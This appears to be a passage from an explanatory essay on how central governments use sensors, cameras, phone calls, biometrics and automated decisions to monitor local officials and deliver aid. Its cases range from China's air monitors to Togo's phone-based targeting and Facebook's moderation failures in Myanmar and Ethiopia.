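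Edmund Morel, a clerk at the Liverpool shipping company that carried the Congo's cargo, concluded without going there that someone was forcing Congolese people to work for nothing. In the late 1890s his job took him to the docks at Antwerp, where he saw ships arrive full of valuable rubber and ivory and leave carrying mainly soldiers, guns and ammunition, with few goods that could have paid for the rubber. The Congolese were not receiving wages either, because the Free State did not let most of them use money. Morel also noticed that more rubber and ivory were arriving than the Free State's published figures showed, which suggested that someone was hiding profits.

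Morel's method resembled the later comparison of Uganda's budgets with its schools' receipts, and it worked because the Free State could not trade without leaving records in a foreign port. But the shipping records could not show who had died or who had killed them, so Morel needed witnesses. After he left the company in 1901, he published accounts from missionaries, some of whom had photographed mutilated people. The British consul, Roger Casement, travelled through the rubber districts in 1903 and collected testimony. His report appeared in 1904, and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association that year to campaign in Britain and abroad.

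Leopold paid journalists to defend him and appointed his own commission of inquiry, which confirmed the main accusations. In 1908, under pressure from other governments and from critics at home, Belgium took over the territory. Publicity was probably not the only cause, because supplies of wild rubber were also running out in some districts. George Washington Williams, an African American writer who had travelled in the Congo, had publicly accused Leopold's government of atrocities in 1890, eighteen years before the takeover. Forced labour continued in other forms under Belgian rule. People elsewhere had been able to write about what was happening in the Congo and vote on it, but the Congolese had no vote before or after 1908.

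Some of the damage has lasted for more than a century. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero compared places just inside and just outside the borders of two former rubber concessions. Leopold's government had drawn these borders with little knowledge of the area, so people on either side had probably lived in similar conditions before then. Today, people inside the former concessions have less education, less wealth and worse health.

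Surveys near one of the borders suggest that local government is part of the reason. The companies had relied on village chiefs to enforce rubber quotas and replaced those who refused. Chiefs inside the former concession still provide fewer public goods than those outside it, and they are more likely to have inherited their positions instead of being elected. Residents, however, trust one another more and are more willing to share income, perhaps because their families had to rely on one another when the authorities were a threat. Because Lowes and Montero compared neighbours, their estimates leave out any harm the Free State did equally on both sides of the border.

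## Sensors and cameras in place of human inspectors

A government that cannot count on newspapers or courts for news of a distant place can put instruments there instead. If a sensor sends its readings straight to the capital, local officials cannot edit them on the way. Automatic measurement has mostly prevented such editing in China's cities and in rural India. Officials and staff then turned to what they could still influence, such as the air around the sensor, the company that maintained it, and the decision whether to punish anyone.

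### Automating China's air monitors

Since 2005 China's central government has judged city leaders partly on whether they met national environmental goals, and for years it relied on those leaders' own environmental bureaus for the figures. Nobody in the capital validated the readings, so a bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Public doubts grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly air-quality readings that were typically higher than the official ones. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent it data in real time, and it published the readings every hour. The network raised an alert if a station's readings differed from those of nearby stations.

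The instruments and method for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same when a city joined the network, so a sudden change in the figures that day would point to earlier tampering. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for such changes at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, so cities had typically been reporting about 65 where the true level was 100. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. The version published in 2022 calls the increase "immediate and lasting".

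The jump in reported PM10 was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that joined on their deadline. Some of the cities that joined earlier might have picked a clean season to hide the jump. Data on other pollutants also suggest deliberate under-reporting. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Beijing judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain by altering the other readings.

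Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had clearly under-reported pollution. Poorer cities and more polluted cities under-reported more, so Beijing had the least accurate information about some of the most polluted places. Residents had been misinformed too. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. However, the government was also publicising air pollution at the time, and Greenstone and colleagues could not separate the effect of that publicity from the effect of automation.

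### Cleaning the air near the sensor

Once the readings became harder for officials to edit, they had a reason to improve the air that the sensors measured. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite estimates to find where the air improved. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in unmonitored areas, although the two had followed similar trends before. The change across whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero.

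The researchers' summary, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), mentions 121 policy documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, such as limits on traffic and coal burning. Satellites detected industrial activity near monitors about 10% less often, and the air there became more humid.

The automatic monitors' readings were accurate, and people who lived near a monitor breathed cleaner air. But the readings had become less representative of the rest of the city, and monitors tend to be in richer, more urban areas. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation and in provinces where residents were less involved in environmental issues. Automatic monitoring therefore seems to have worked better where residents were also paying attention.

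*Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) reached a more favourable conclusion from 177 cities that received their first monitors in 2015. Local governments became 60% more likely to take action against firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor. The central government set the number of monitors in each city based on its population and area, which made it possible to compare similar cities with different numbers. Each extra monitor increased enforcement by about 20% and, according to satellite data, reduced pollution across the city by about 3%. These effects appeared only where the mayor still had a realistic chance of promotion.

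The two findings may be compatible. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of automation on cities in general, including large ones that already had monitors. Axbard and Deng measured the effect of having more monitors, in a sample where a typical city was assigned only three. Officials can keep the air clean around three monitors without doing much about the rest of the city, but each additional monitor makes this harder.

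### Doing business with the monitor

Local officials could also physically reach the automated instruments. Some sprayed water near the sensors to reduce the particles in the air. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low.

In 2016 the central government took the stations from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It designed the contracts to keep the firms independent. Each firm worked in cities scattered across several provinces, and no firm ran the stations in its home city. Most provinces had two operators so that Beijing could compare neighbouring cities. The environment ministry paid all the operating costs, but a city could still hire its operator for other work, such as monitoring air and water in industrial zones.

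Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, used procurement records to test whether cities took advantage of this. They compared each city's dealings with its own operator to its dealings with the other five firms, so a general increase in monitoring spending would not affect the result. Before the reform, a city and a firm that did business at some point had a 12.5% chance of signing a new contract in any quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the city's own operator than for the other firms.

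After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3–5% less pollution, but satellite readings around them did not change. The city's inspectors also changed which factories they penalised. Before the contracts, about 3% of the factories in the sample received an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter. Afterwards, the rate for factories within 15 kilometres of a station fell by about 2 percentage points relative to factories 30–45 kilometres away, partly because inspectors penalised the distant factories more. These distant factories tended to be smaller and less polluting.

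The case for collusion is circumstantial, because Fisman and colleagues did not observe anyone agreeing to trade contracts for low readings. Reported pollution fell while satellite readings did not, which a city's growing familiarity with its operator would not explain. The best evidence of a motive comes from officials' ages. City party secretaries have little chance of promotion after 57, and the increase in contracts appeared only in cities whose secretary would be 57 or younger at the next national congress.

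Hiring outside firms probably still helped overall. Axbard and Deng found that station readings matched satellite data more closely once the firms took over, and that monitors then did more to reduce pollution. They are cautious about treating this as cause and effect. Much of the benefit may have disappeared in cities that signed contracts with their operators. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in the more polluted of these cities, actual pollution fell by less than it otherwise would have, with a shortfall equal to 65–130% of the monitoring programme's average gain.

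The government could have banned operators from working for the cities they monitored, but Fisman and colleagues suggest that this might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations. This problem is common where few companies are qualified, because the firms best able to check an authority may also depend on it for business.

### Cameras for teachers and clocks for nurses

Air monitors measure a result that officials can influence in many ways. Attendance is simpler, and two experiments in the Indian district of Udaipur show how much the effect of recording it depends on who uses the record. The charity Seva Mandir, which later supplied time clocks for nurses, ran small village schools there with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent.

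In 2003 Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the beginning and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on the picture. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. The teacher's monthly pay in rupees was

500 + 50 × (days worked beyond 10)

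with a minimum of 500. Someone who worked 20 days therefore earned 1,000 rupees, the flat salary at the 56 comparison schools.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) measured attendance with unannounced visits, so it did not have to rely on the cameras. Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% at the other schools. Teachers in both groups were equally likely to be teaching when present, so pupils at the camera schools got more days of instruction. After a year, these pupils scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in tests. After two and a half years, they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to a formal school, which required passing an exam.

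Teachers did little to cheat the cameras. The researchers could compare a visit with that day's photographs in 1,337 cases. In 4% of them, the teacher had left in the middle of the day but was there for both photographs.

The cameras mattered mainly because pay depended on them. If a teacher has worked only five days when five working days remain in the month, even perfect attendance would bring the total to just ten. The teacher will earn 500 rupees whether or not the school opens again that month, though the camera still records every absence. Duflo and colleagues found that teachers who could no longer earn a bonus at the end of a month came to work more as soon as the next month began, while teachers already earning the bonus showed no such jump. In the researchers' model, the financial incentive alone could explain all of the difference in attendance between the two groups of schools.

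The nurses' time clocks also had pay attached, but there the health service decided which absences to excuse.

| | Teachers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Seva Mandir | Government health service |
| Who collected the record | Seva Mandir | Seva Mandir |
| Who decided what an absence cost | Seva Mandir, by a fixed formula | Supervisors in the health service |
| Staff's power to resist | Weak, with yearly contracts and many applicants for each job | Stronger, since most were permanent staff |
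| Effect on attendance | Large for 30 months and smaller but still present after four years | Large for six months and gone after about sixteen |

Besides claiming more exempt days, some nurses broke the clocks. Banerjee and colleagues report that several clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken clock did not have to stamp in until she met a monitor who could replace it, so staying away kept her unmonitored for longer. Seva Mandir eventually required nurses to bring broken clocks to its office.

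Full days of attendance collapsed, but recorded absences did not rise, because exempt days and machine faults replaced the full days. The researchers confirmed that nurses were not attending more meetings. The additional exemptions were for field activities such as surveys, which nobody could check, and health officials would not share their own lists of exemptions. On paper, everyone had followed the rules, so the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone.

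Recording more absences raises a nurse's chance of being punished for one only if someone acts on the records. If an inspector catches one absence in ten and punishes every one he catches, the chance is 10%. If a clock records every absence but supervisors excuse nine out of ten, the chance is still 10%, and the nurse has no more reason to come to work than before.

Few people complained about the nurses' absence, because few had used the health centres even when the nurses were there. Most households already paid private practitioners or traditional healers, and village councils had little power over the health service. Officials therefore heard almost entirely from nurses who wanted the scheme to fail.

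### Telephoning the farmers

A centre can also ask people directly whether they received what it sent them. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began paying farmers a grant for seeds, fertiliser and other costs. Its agricultural officers had to deliver cheques worth about $900 million to 5.7 million farmers, preferably before the monsoon. The state told about a quarter of its 498 local officers, chosen at random, that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers and report the results to the officers and their superiors.

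In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) used bank records to see which farmers cashed a cheque. In areas without phone monitoring, 83% did. Announcing the monitoring raised this by 1.3 percentage points, which cut the number of farmers who went unpaid by 7.8%. Deliveries before the monsoon rose by 2.4 points from 69%. The effect was modest, but the monitoring cost only 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

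The calls had two advantages over a complaints line. The call centre chose whom to contact, so it could reach people who might be afraid to complain or think it pointless. India registered only 8,292 complaints about its subsidised food programme between 2012 and 2016, although the programme served hundreds of millions of people and lost about a third of its food. The calls also bypassed the officers whose work they measured. Only about 60% of farmers had a listed mobile number, but Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that officers neglected the others.

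The farmers' answers matched the bank records 89% of the time. The researchers considered this accurate enough to identify officers who needed prompting, but perhaps not to justify serious action against anyone without several rounds of calls.

The reports reached officers only after they had delivered about 95% of the cheques they would ever deliver, so the officers were responding to the prospect of being measured. No bonus or penalty depended on the results, and the trial covered a single round of payments, so it cannot show whether officers would have kept trying once they learned that poor results had no consequences. Udaipur's nurses attended well only at first. Telangana's leaders wanted the money to arrive, and Muralidharan and colleagues expect phone monitoring to help only where a government wants this. Phone monitoring also misses anyone whom local officials have left off the list,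 since the call centre has no reason to phone them.

### How Wuhan bypassed the disease-reporting system

Some local officials in China hid the SARS epidemic in its early phase. After the epidemic, China launched an online disease-reporting system, a much larger attempt to get information past local officials. Local governments paid about two-thirds of the cost, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. By April 2014, 98% of health facilities at county level and above were using the system.

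*Centralization vs Decentralization in Covid-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2022) describes China's online system for reporting infectious diseases. A doctor reported a case to the hospital's public health office, which entered it online. The entry automatically alerted the local disease control centre, and health authorities in Beijing could see it too. Official standards required hospitals to report unknown infectious diseases within two hours, but the standards were not legally binding. The national disease control centre managed the system but had no authority over hospitals, because hospitals and local health officials took orders from city and provincial leaders.

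In December 2019 hospitals in Wuhan reported their first cases of an unexplained pneumonia by telephone. On 30 December the city's health commission ordered hospitals to email it details of such cases that afternoon. In early January hospitals needed approval from the city and then the province to enter a confirmed case in the national system. Local authorities also narrowed the definition to count only patients who had been exposed to a particular seafood market. The city reported no new confirmed cases between 5 and 17 January, a period that included the annual meetings of the city and provincial legislatures.

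*Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Dali Yang, 2026) compares the system to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. In spring 2019, the director of the national disease control centre said he was "very confident" that China would not have another SARS. He learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December that year.

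Local suppression was one problem. Another was that doctors had for years underused a related scheme for reporting pneumonia of unknown cause, and many knew little about it. According to *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, during a bird flu outbreak in 2013 health authorities let doctors report such cases without an expert committee's approval. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories and investigators could not keep up, so the authorities restored the old procedure, and reporting fell again. A centre that wants local staff to report everything also needs enough people to investigate their reports.

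Beijing did have some information once it had heard about the outbreak. Several national laboratories were working to identify the virus by the first days of January, and the national health commission sent experts to Wuhan. Dali Yang argues that officials and experts relied too heavily on the theory that people were catching the disease from market animals. Better reports might have corrected them. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a local investigation report from 30 December that mentioned several infected members of one family. It suggests that national experts would probably have recognised human-to-human spread earlier if they had seen this report. They did not reach that conclusion for another three weeks.

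A law passed in 2007 put China's local governments in charge of all but the most serious health emergencies, so the national health commission could only advise the authorities in Wuhan. On 15 January the commission's director reportedly suggested restricting mass gatherings, but the local authorities went ahead with a New Year banquet that helped spread the disease. China revised its infectious disease law and passed a new law on public health emergencies in 2025. Dali Yang thinks the reforms since the outbreak have made the health system more capable but have not removed the political pressures on the people who run it.

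## Automated decisions on aid and speech without appeal

Air monitors and time clocks supply information, and an official then decides whether to fine the factory or dock the nurse's pay. Other systems make the decision automatically. A scanner in a ration shop rejects a customer whose fingerprint it cannot match, and the shopkeeper may have no way to overrule it. Such systems can reach people the state never reached before, but some of their mistakes are unusually hard for central officials to see.

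### How wrongly refused people drop out of the data

Suppose an agency has enough money to pay 290 out of 1,000 people and wants to reach the poorest. It estimates everyone's wealth and pays the 290 people with the lowest estimates. The figures below assume the accuracy of a system that Togo used in 2020.

| | Among the poorest 290 | Better off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 136 | 154 | 290 |
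| Refused | 154 | 556 | 710 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error rate, the share of poor people whom the system refuses, is 154/290, or 53%. The inclusion error rate, the share of payments that go to better-off people, is also 154/290. The two rates match because the agency makes exactly as many payments as there are poor people, so each payment to someone better off leaves a poor person without one.

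The agency could truthfully report that the system was 69% accurate, because it classified 692 of the 1,000 people correctly. That sounds much better than saying it missed more than half of the poor. But choosing 290 people at random would be about 59% accurate, since most people are not poor and most are refused aid.

The agency can also find wrong payments much more easily than wrong refusals. It knows the names of the 290 people it pays, so it can visit them and discover the 154 wrong payments. The 154 people it wrongly refused are scattered among 710 it has no further contact with. If it waits for complaints and a tenth of them complain, it will hear of about 15. Wrong payments will then seem ten times as common as wrong refusals, although the numbers are equal, and the agency may respond by making its rules stricter.

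### Fingerprints for rations in Jharkhand

In 2016, the year before Santoshi Kumari died, Jharkhand began requiring people to prove their identity with a fingerprint when they collected subsidised grain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with a randomised experiment in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 chosen at random got the fingerprint machines first.

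The machines alone did not reduce leakage, the share of grain that never reached the people it was meant for. The state kept sending each shop its full allocation regardless of what the machine recorded, so a shopkeeper could still give customers less than they were due and sell the rest. The average household received about as much grain as before and spent slightly more time and money getting it. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, just under a quarter of the total, lost about 10% of the value of their benefits.

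In mid-2017 the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop's records showed unsold grain, the state deducted that amount from the next delivery. In an invented example, a shop receives 1,000 kilograms a month, hands over 800 and illegally sells 200. After ten months, the records show 2,000 kilograms in a storeroom that is empty. When the deductions begin, the state sends nothing, and customers who have done nothing wrong get no grain.

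Leakage fell sharply during this period, but so did the amount households received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5–2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. Although shopkeepers had taken the missing grain, part of what the state recovered came out of customers' benefits. The state abandoned the deductions within months, after protests from shopkeepers and cardholders.

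The evidence for the fall in leakage is weaker than the evidence about the machines. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder on the website Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that public summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had proved fingerprint checks reduced leakage. The randomised comparison found no reduction. The later falls in leakage and in what households received come from comparing months before and after the deductions started, so other changes at the time could have contributed to both. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their interpretation.

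They also looked for the households behind a sample of ration cards that officials had cancelled in ten of the state's districts. They found that about nine in ten of the cards belonged to real households, despite the food secretary's claim about fakes and duplicates.

Biometric checks do not always have this effect. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by the same three economists, reported on a randomised trial of biometric smartcards for pensions and public-works wages in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Leakage from the works programme fell by about 40%, payments arrived faster, and the economists found no sign that the cards had excluded anyone. Andhra Pradesh let officials pay people who had no card or whose fingerprints did not scan. Such discretion can hide abuse, as with the nurses' exempt days in Udaipur, but in Andhra Pradesh it protected people while the technology was still unreliable.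 Jharkhand could have kept a similar fallback for unlinked households and, before it began making deductions, written off the grain that shopkeepers had already stolen.

### Choosing recipients by phone in Togo

In April 2020 Togo's government wanted to pay informal workers who had lost their income under a COVID-19 lockdown, but it had no register of poor households. Its largest aid programme reached only 60,000 households. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) reports that a small team built a payment platform in ten days. People dialled a short code on any mobile phone and entered their voter card number. The system checked their occupation and home area against the electoral roll and sent money to the phones of those who qualified. The platform crashed on the first day under 3.9 million attempted registrations, but within a week almost 450,000 people had been paid. By March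 2021 the Novissi programme had paid 819,972 people.

This speed would have been impossible with household visits, especially during a pandemic. Applicants also dealt directly with the central system, so no village chief could leave his rivals off the list.

Later in 2020 the charity GiveDirectly funded an extension to rural areas, with enough money for about 57,000 people. The electoral roll was little help there because it could not distinguish poor farmers from slightly less poor ones. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed with the government:

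- A model had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in the country from satellite images. The government used these estimates to select the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.
- Interviewers telephoned thousands of people thought to live in those cantons and asked about their possessions and living conditions.
- The researchers matched the answers to each person's phone records, such as when and where they made calls and how they used mobile money. They trained a second model to predict poverty from these patterns.
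- The model scored other subscribers, and the programme paid the registered applicants with the lowest scores.

The budget could cover 29% of registrants, so Aiken and colleagues compared this method with others by how many of the poorest 29% each would miss. The right-hand column comes from a simulation of a national programme.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
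|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first, as in the original Novissi | 78% | 76% |
| Survey of each household's assets and members | No data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone method missed fewer poor people than any other method available to Togo at the time. A full household survey would have done better, but Togo did not have one. The original rule looks worse than a lottery because it was meant to help people who had lost work in the lockdown, and they were not necessarily the poorest.

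The researchers were evaluating their own system, and their measure of true poverty in the rural programme was an estimate based on household characteristics. It captured roughly half of the variation in what people consumed. The method also needs recent data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10–14%, nearly enough to cancel the gain over choosing recipients by area.

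The table leaves out everyone who never received a score. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest people registered at the same rate as everyone else and the model selected 47% of those who registered, the programme would have paid about 14% of the poorest. Even a perfect model would have raised that figure to only about 29%. Some applicants also had no recent phone records for the model to score.

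Among phone owners, the model did not wrongly refuse women more often than men. But in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so a programme could pass that fairness test and still miss most women there.

The ministry hired a call centre with a free number for problems with Novissi registration and payment. For the rural extension, GiveDirectly's *Aperçu du programme* listed 855 as the number for questions and complaints, and staff also contacted some recipients to check that the money had arrived. According to the same page, the short code was the only way to register, and the government had sent no agents to help. Someone who lived in an eligible canton but had a voter card from elsewhere did not qualify. The page gave no procedure for contesting a refusal. An applicant whom a model has scored as too rich needs someone who can review the evidence and change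 the decision, not just a call centre that can find a lost payment.

People without phones could not make the call. Webster, Boko and Akogbeto note in *G2PX in Togo*, a World Bank case study of the urban programme, that nearly a third of the population had no mobile phone. They recommend letting people register in person and collect payments over the counter where necessary.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared three ways of selecting poor households in southern Bangladesh: phone records, household surveys, and meetings at which neighbours chose the poorest families. They measured the consumption of about 5,000 households to check who was poor. Surveys were the most accurate, followed by phone records and then the meetings, although the meetings were more likely to select widows and widowers. Whether phone-based selection is worth using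 elsewhere also depends on cost.

However, surveys are expensive. In a hypothetical programme with a $1 million budget and 500,000 households to screen, a survey costing $1 per household would use half the budget. Taking such costs into account, the Bangladesh study estimates that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. The study compares accuracy at one point in time, and its welfare calculation omits the value of being able to challenge a refusal. An agency could spend some of the savings from using phone records on home visits to a random sample of rejected applicants, which would at least measure the exclusion error.

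### South Africa's grant in court

South Africa also introduced a digital grant in 2020, the Social Relief of Distress grant, for people of working age with almost no income. It now pays 370 rand (about $20) a month to about 8 million people. Applicants must receive less than 625 rand a month, and the social security agency checks their bank accounts every month. allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* reports that these checks often exclude people because a friend or relative has sent them money. According to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Where social and economic justice meet*, the agency also relied on outdated databases.

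Refused applicants could appeal. At a court hearing in August 2026, the groups challenging the system said that the databases had a 33% error rate and that officials had rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts 2026, Daily Maverick). These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, but if they are even roughly right, appeals corrected very few of the mistakes. Checking the same database again on appeal will usually produce the same result.

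In January 2025 a judge in Pretoria declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid. According to the summary of the Gauteng High Court (2025) judgment, the judge also found the failure to pay successful applicants unlawful. The judge ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income threshold over time. The orders addressed the rules the system enforced and the lack of any other way to apply for the grant. They left the government free to keep using computers to check claims, although an article in The Conversation describes the judgment as a ruling against the automated vetting system.

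The government appealed. At the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, judges asked whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones, internet access or digital skills, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The court had not ruled as of 25 November, Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has meanwhile extended the grant to March 2028.

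Much of the dispute is about money. The Treasury told the appeal court that carrying out the orders could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the Treasury objects to the judge's assumption that the state should have budgeted for about 18 million eligible people instead of 8 to 10 million. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that helped bring the case, accuses the Treasury of imposing unlawful requirements on applicants to hold down spending. Whatever the Treasury intended, wrongful refusals save the state money, so a government under financial pressure has little reason to look for them.

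It took many institutions to correct the system, even provisionally. The think tank and a grassroots campaign called #PayTheGrants brought the case, public-interest lawyers represented them, and 79 applicants gave sworn statements. A judge had the power to overrule the ministry and the Treasury. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* explains that, in the appeal, the court admitted a research organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, to advise it on automated decisions. Reporters followed the case throughout, and officials had to explain the delay to a parliamentary committee.

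The case number dates from 2023, so even with this help, the applicants have waited about three years without a final answer. An applicant in Togo's rural programme or a refugee in Kakuma would have struggled to find most of these institutions.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Social media companies also make automated decisions about people in places where they may have no office. Their software and reviewers apply company rules on speech to posts in languages that few of their employees can read. They can remove harmless posts or leave up dangerous ones. Facebook's worst failures in Myanmar were dangerous posts that it left up.

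Mobile internet spread rapidly through Myanmar after 2014, and many people used it only for Facebook. Army officers, nationalist monks and others posted attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants on police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

Facebook's rules already banned hate speech, but only two of the people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 spoke Burmese, Steve Stecklow of Reuters found in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Facebook's translation tool translated a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims as an English sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya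 or other Muslims that were still online in August 2018, including some that had been up for years.

Burmese text was also difficult to process. Many phones in Myanmar used a font system called Zawgyi, which stores letters differently from the international standard, Unicode. Software built for one system misreads parts of text written in the other, so a filter could miss a word it was built to detect.

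With so few reviewers, Facebook relied on local organisations to report dangerous content. In September 2017 people spread chain messages on its Messenger service warning Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later credited the company's systems with detecting them. Six groups in Myanmar replied in an open letter that they had reported the messages themselves, by email, after the messages had been circulating for days.

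A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not measure how much violence Facebook caused, and called for an independent examination of whether posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence. Myanmar's army had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived and could have attacked them without it. *The Social Atrocity* (Amnesty International, 2022) goes further than the mission and argues that Facebook's algorithms substantially contributed to the atrocities by promoting posts that provoked strong reactions.

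Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By then it had hired about 100 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and had removed the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief and other military figures. These substantial changes came more than a year after the expulsions began.

National regulation of Facebook could have made matters worse in Myanmar. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that military personnel had secretly run some of the pages spreading hatred. A government that controlled Facebook's decisions would probably have protected those pages and removed its critics' posts.

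### Ethiopia and the Kenyan courts

Facebook faced a similar problem in Ethiopia, a country with more than 80 languages, when war broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021 showed that the company had known it lacked adequate software for detecting hate speech in the main Ethiopian languages. Haugen told the US Senate that the way Facebook ranked posts was fanning ethnic violence there.

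The company replied that it had been investing in Ethiopia for two years. It said its staff could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali, and its software could detect hate speech in the first two. From May to October 2021 it had removed more than 92,000 pieces of content in Ethiopia for breaking its hate speech rules, and it had found about 98% of them before any user reported them.

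The 98% is a share of what Facebook removed. As with ration cards, the statistic leaves out the missed cases, so it can rise when moderation gets worse. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful messages. Facebook removes 900 that its software finds and another 100 that users report, so the software accounts for 90% of removals. If the reporting tool then stops working for most users and only 20 reports get through, the software's share rises to 98%, although 80 more hateful messages stay online.

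In June 2022 the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove, with the Ethiopian researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen, tested the system by submitting 12 advertisements in Amharic containing hate speech, including calls to kill people. Facebook approved all 12. The groups reported this to the company and submitted two more a week later, which Facebook also approved. The groups withdrew the advertisements before anyone could see them. Facebook had also approved all eight advertisements in a similar test in Burmese three months earlier, almost four years after it promised to do better in Myanmar.

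Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the Ethiopian advertisements should not have been approved. It added that it had invested heavily in local staff and detection, but that people and machines still made mistakes. The tests were small and used advertisements, which Facebook may check differently from ordinary posts. But the messages were blatant, and Facebook reviews advertisements before they run.

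In October 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of crimes and gave details of where he lived. His son Abrham reported the posts to Facebook. Gunmen killed the professor outside his home on 3 November. According to Abrham, Facebook told him eight days after the killing that one of the posts had broken its rules.

In December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want Meta to stop its algorithms from promoting hatred, hire more reviewers for African languages and pay about $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. They could sue in Nairobi partly because a contractor there had reviewed posts from Ethiopia and other African countries for Facebook.

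Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company not registered in the country. In April 2025, more than three years after the killing, the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta was responsible for any death. Ethiopians have therefore got further in a neighbouring country's courts than through Facebook's own complaints process. In a separate case, Kenya's Court of Appeal had ruled in September 2024 that the Nairobi moderators could sue Meta in Kenya over their working conditions.

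### What moderation looks like now

In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less serious violations, it would wait for someone to report a post before acting. Meta said its filters had been removing too many harmless posts. In the table's terms, it accepted more missed violations in exchange for fewer wrongful removals.

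Meta's change could benefit speakers of languages that its filters handle poorly by reducing wrongful removals. But Meta would also search less for harmful posts itself and rely more on users to report them, and a reviewer who does not know the place may mistake a threat in a local dialect for something minor.

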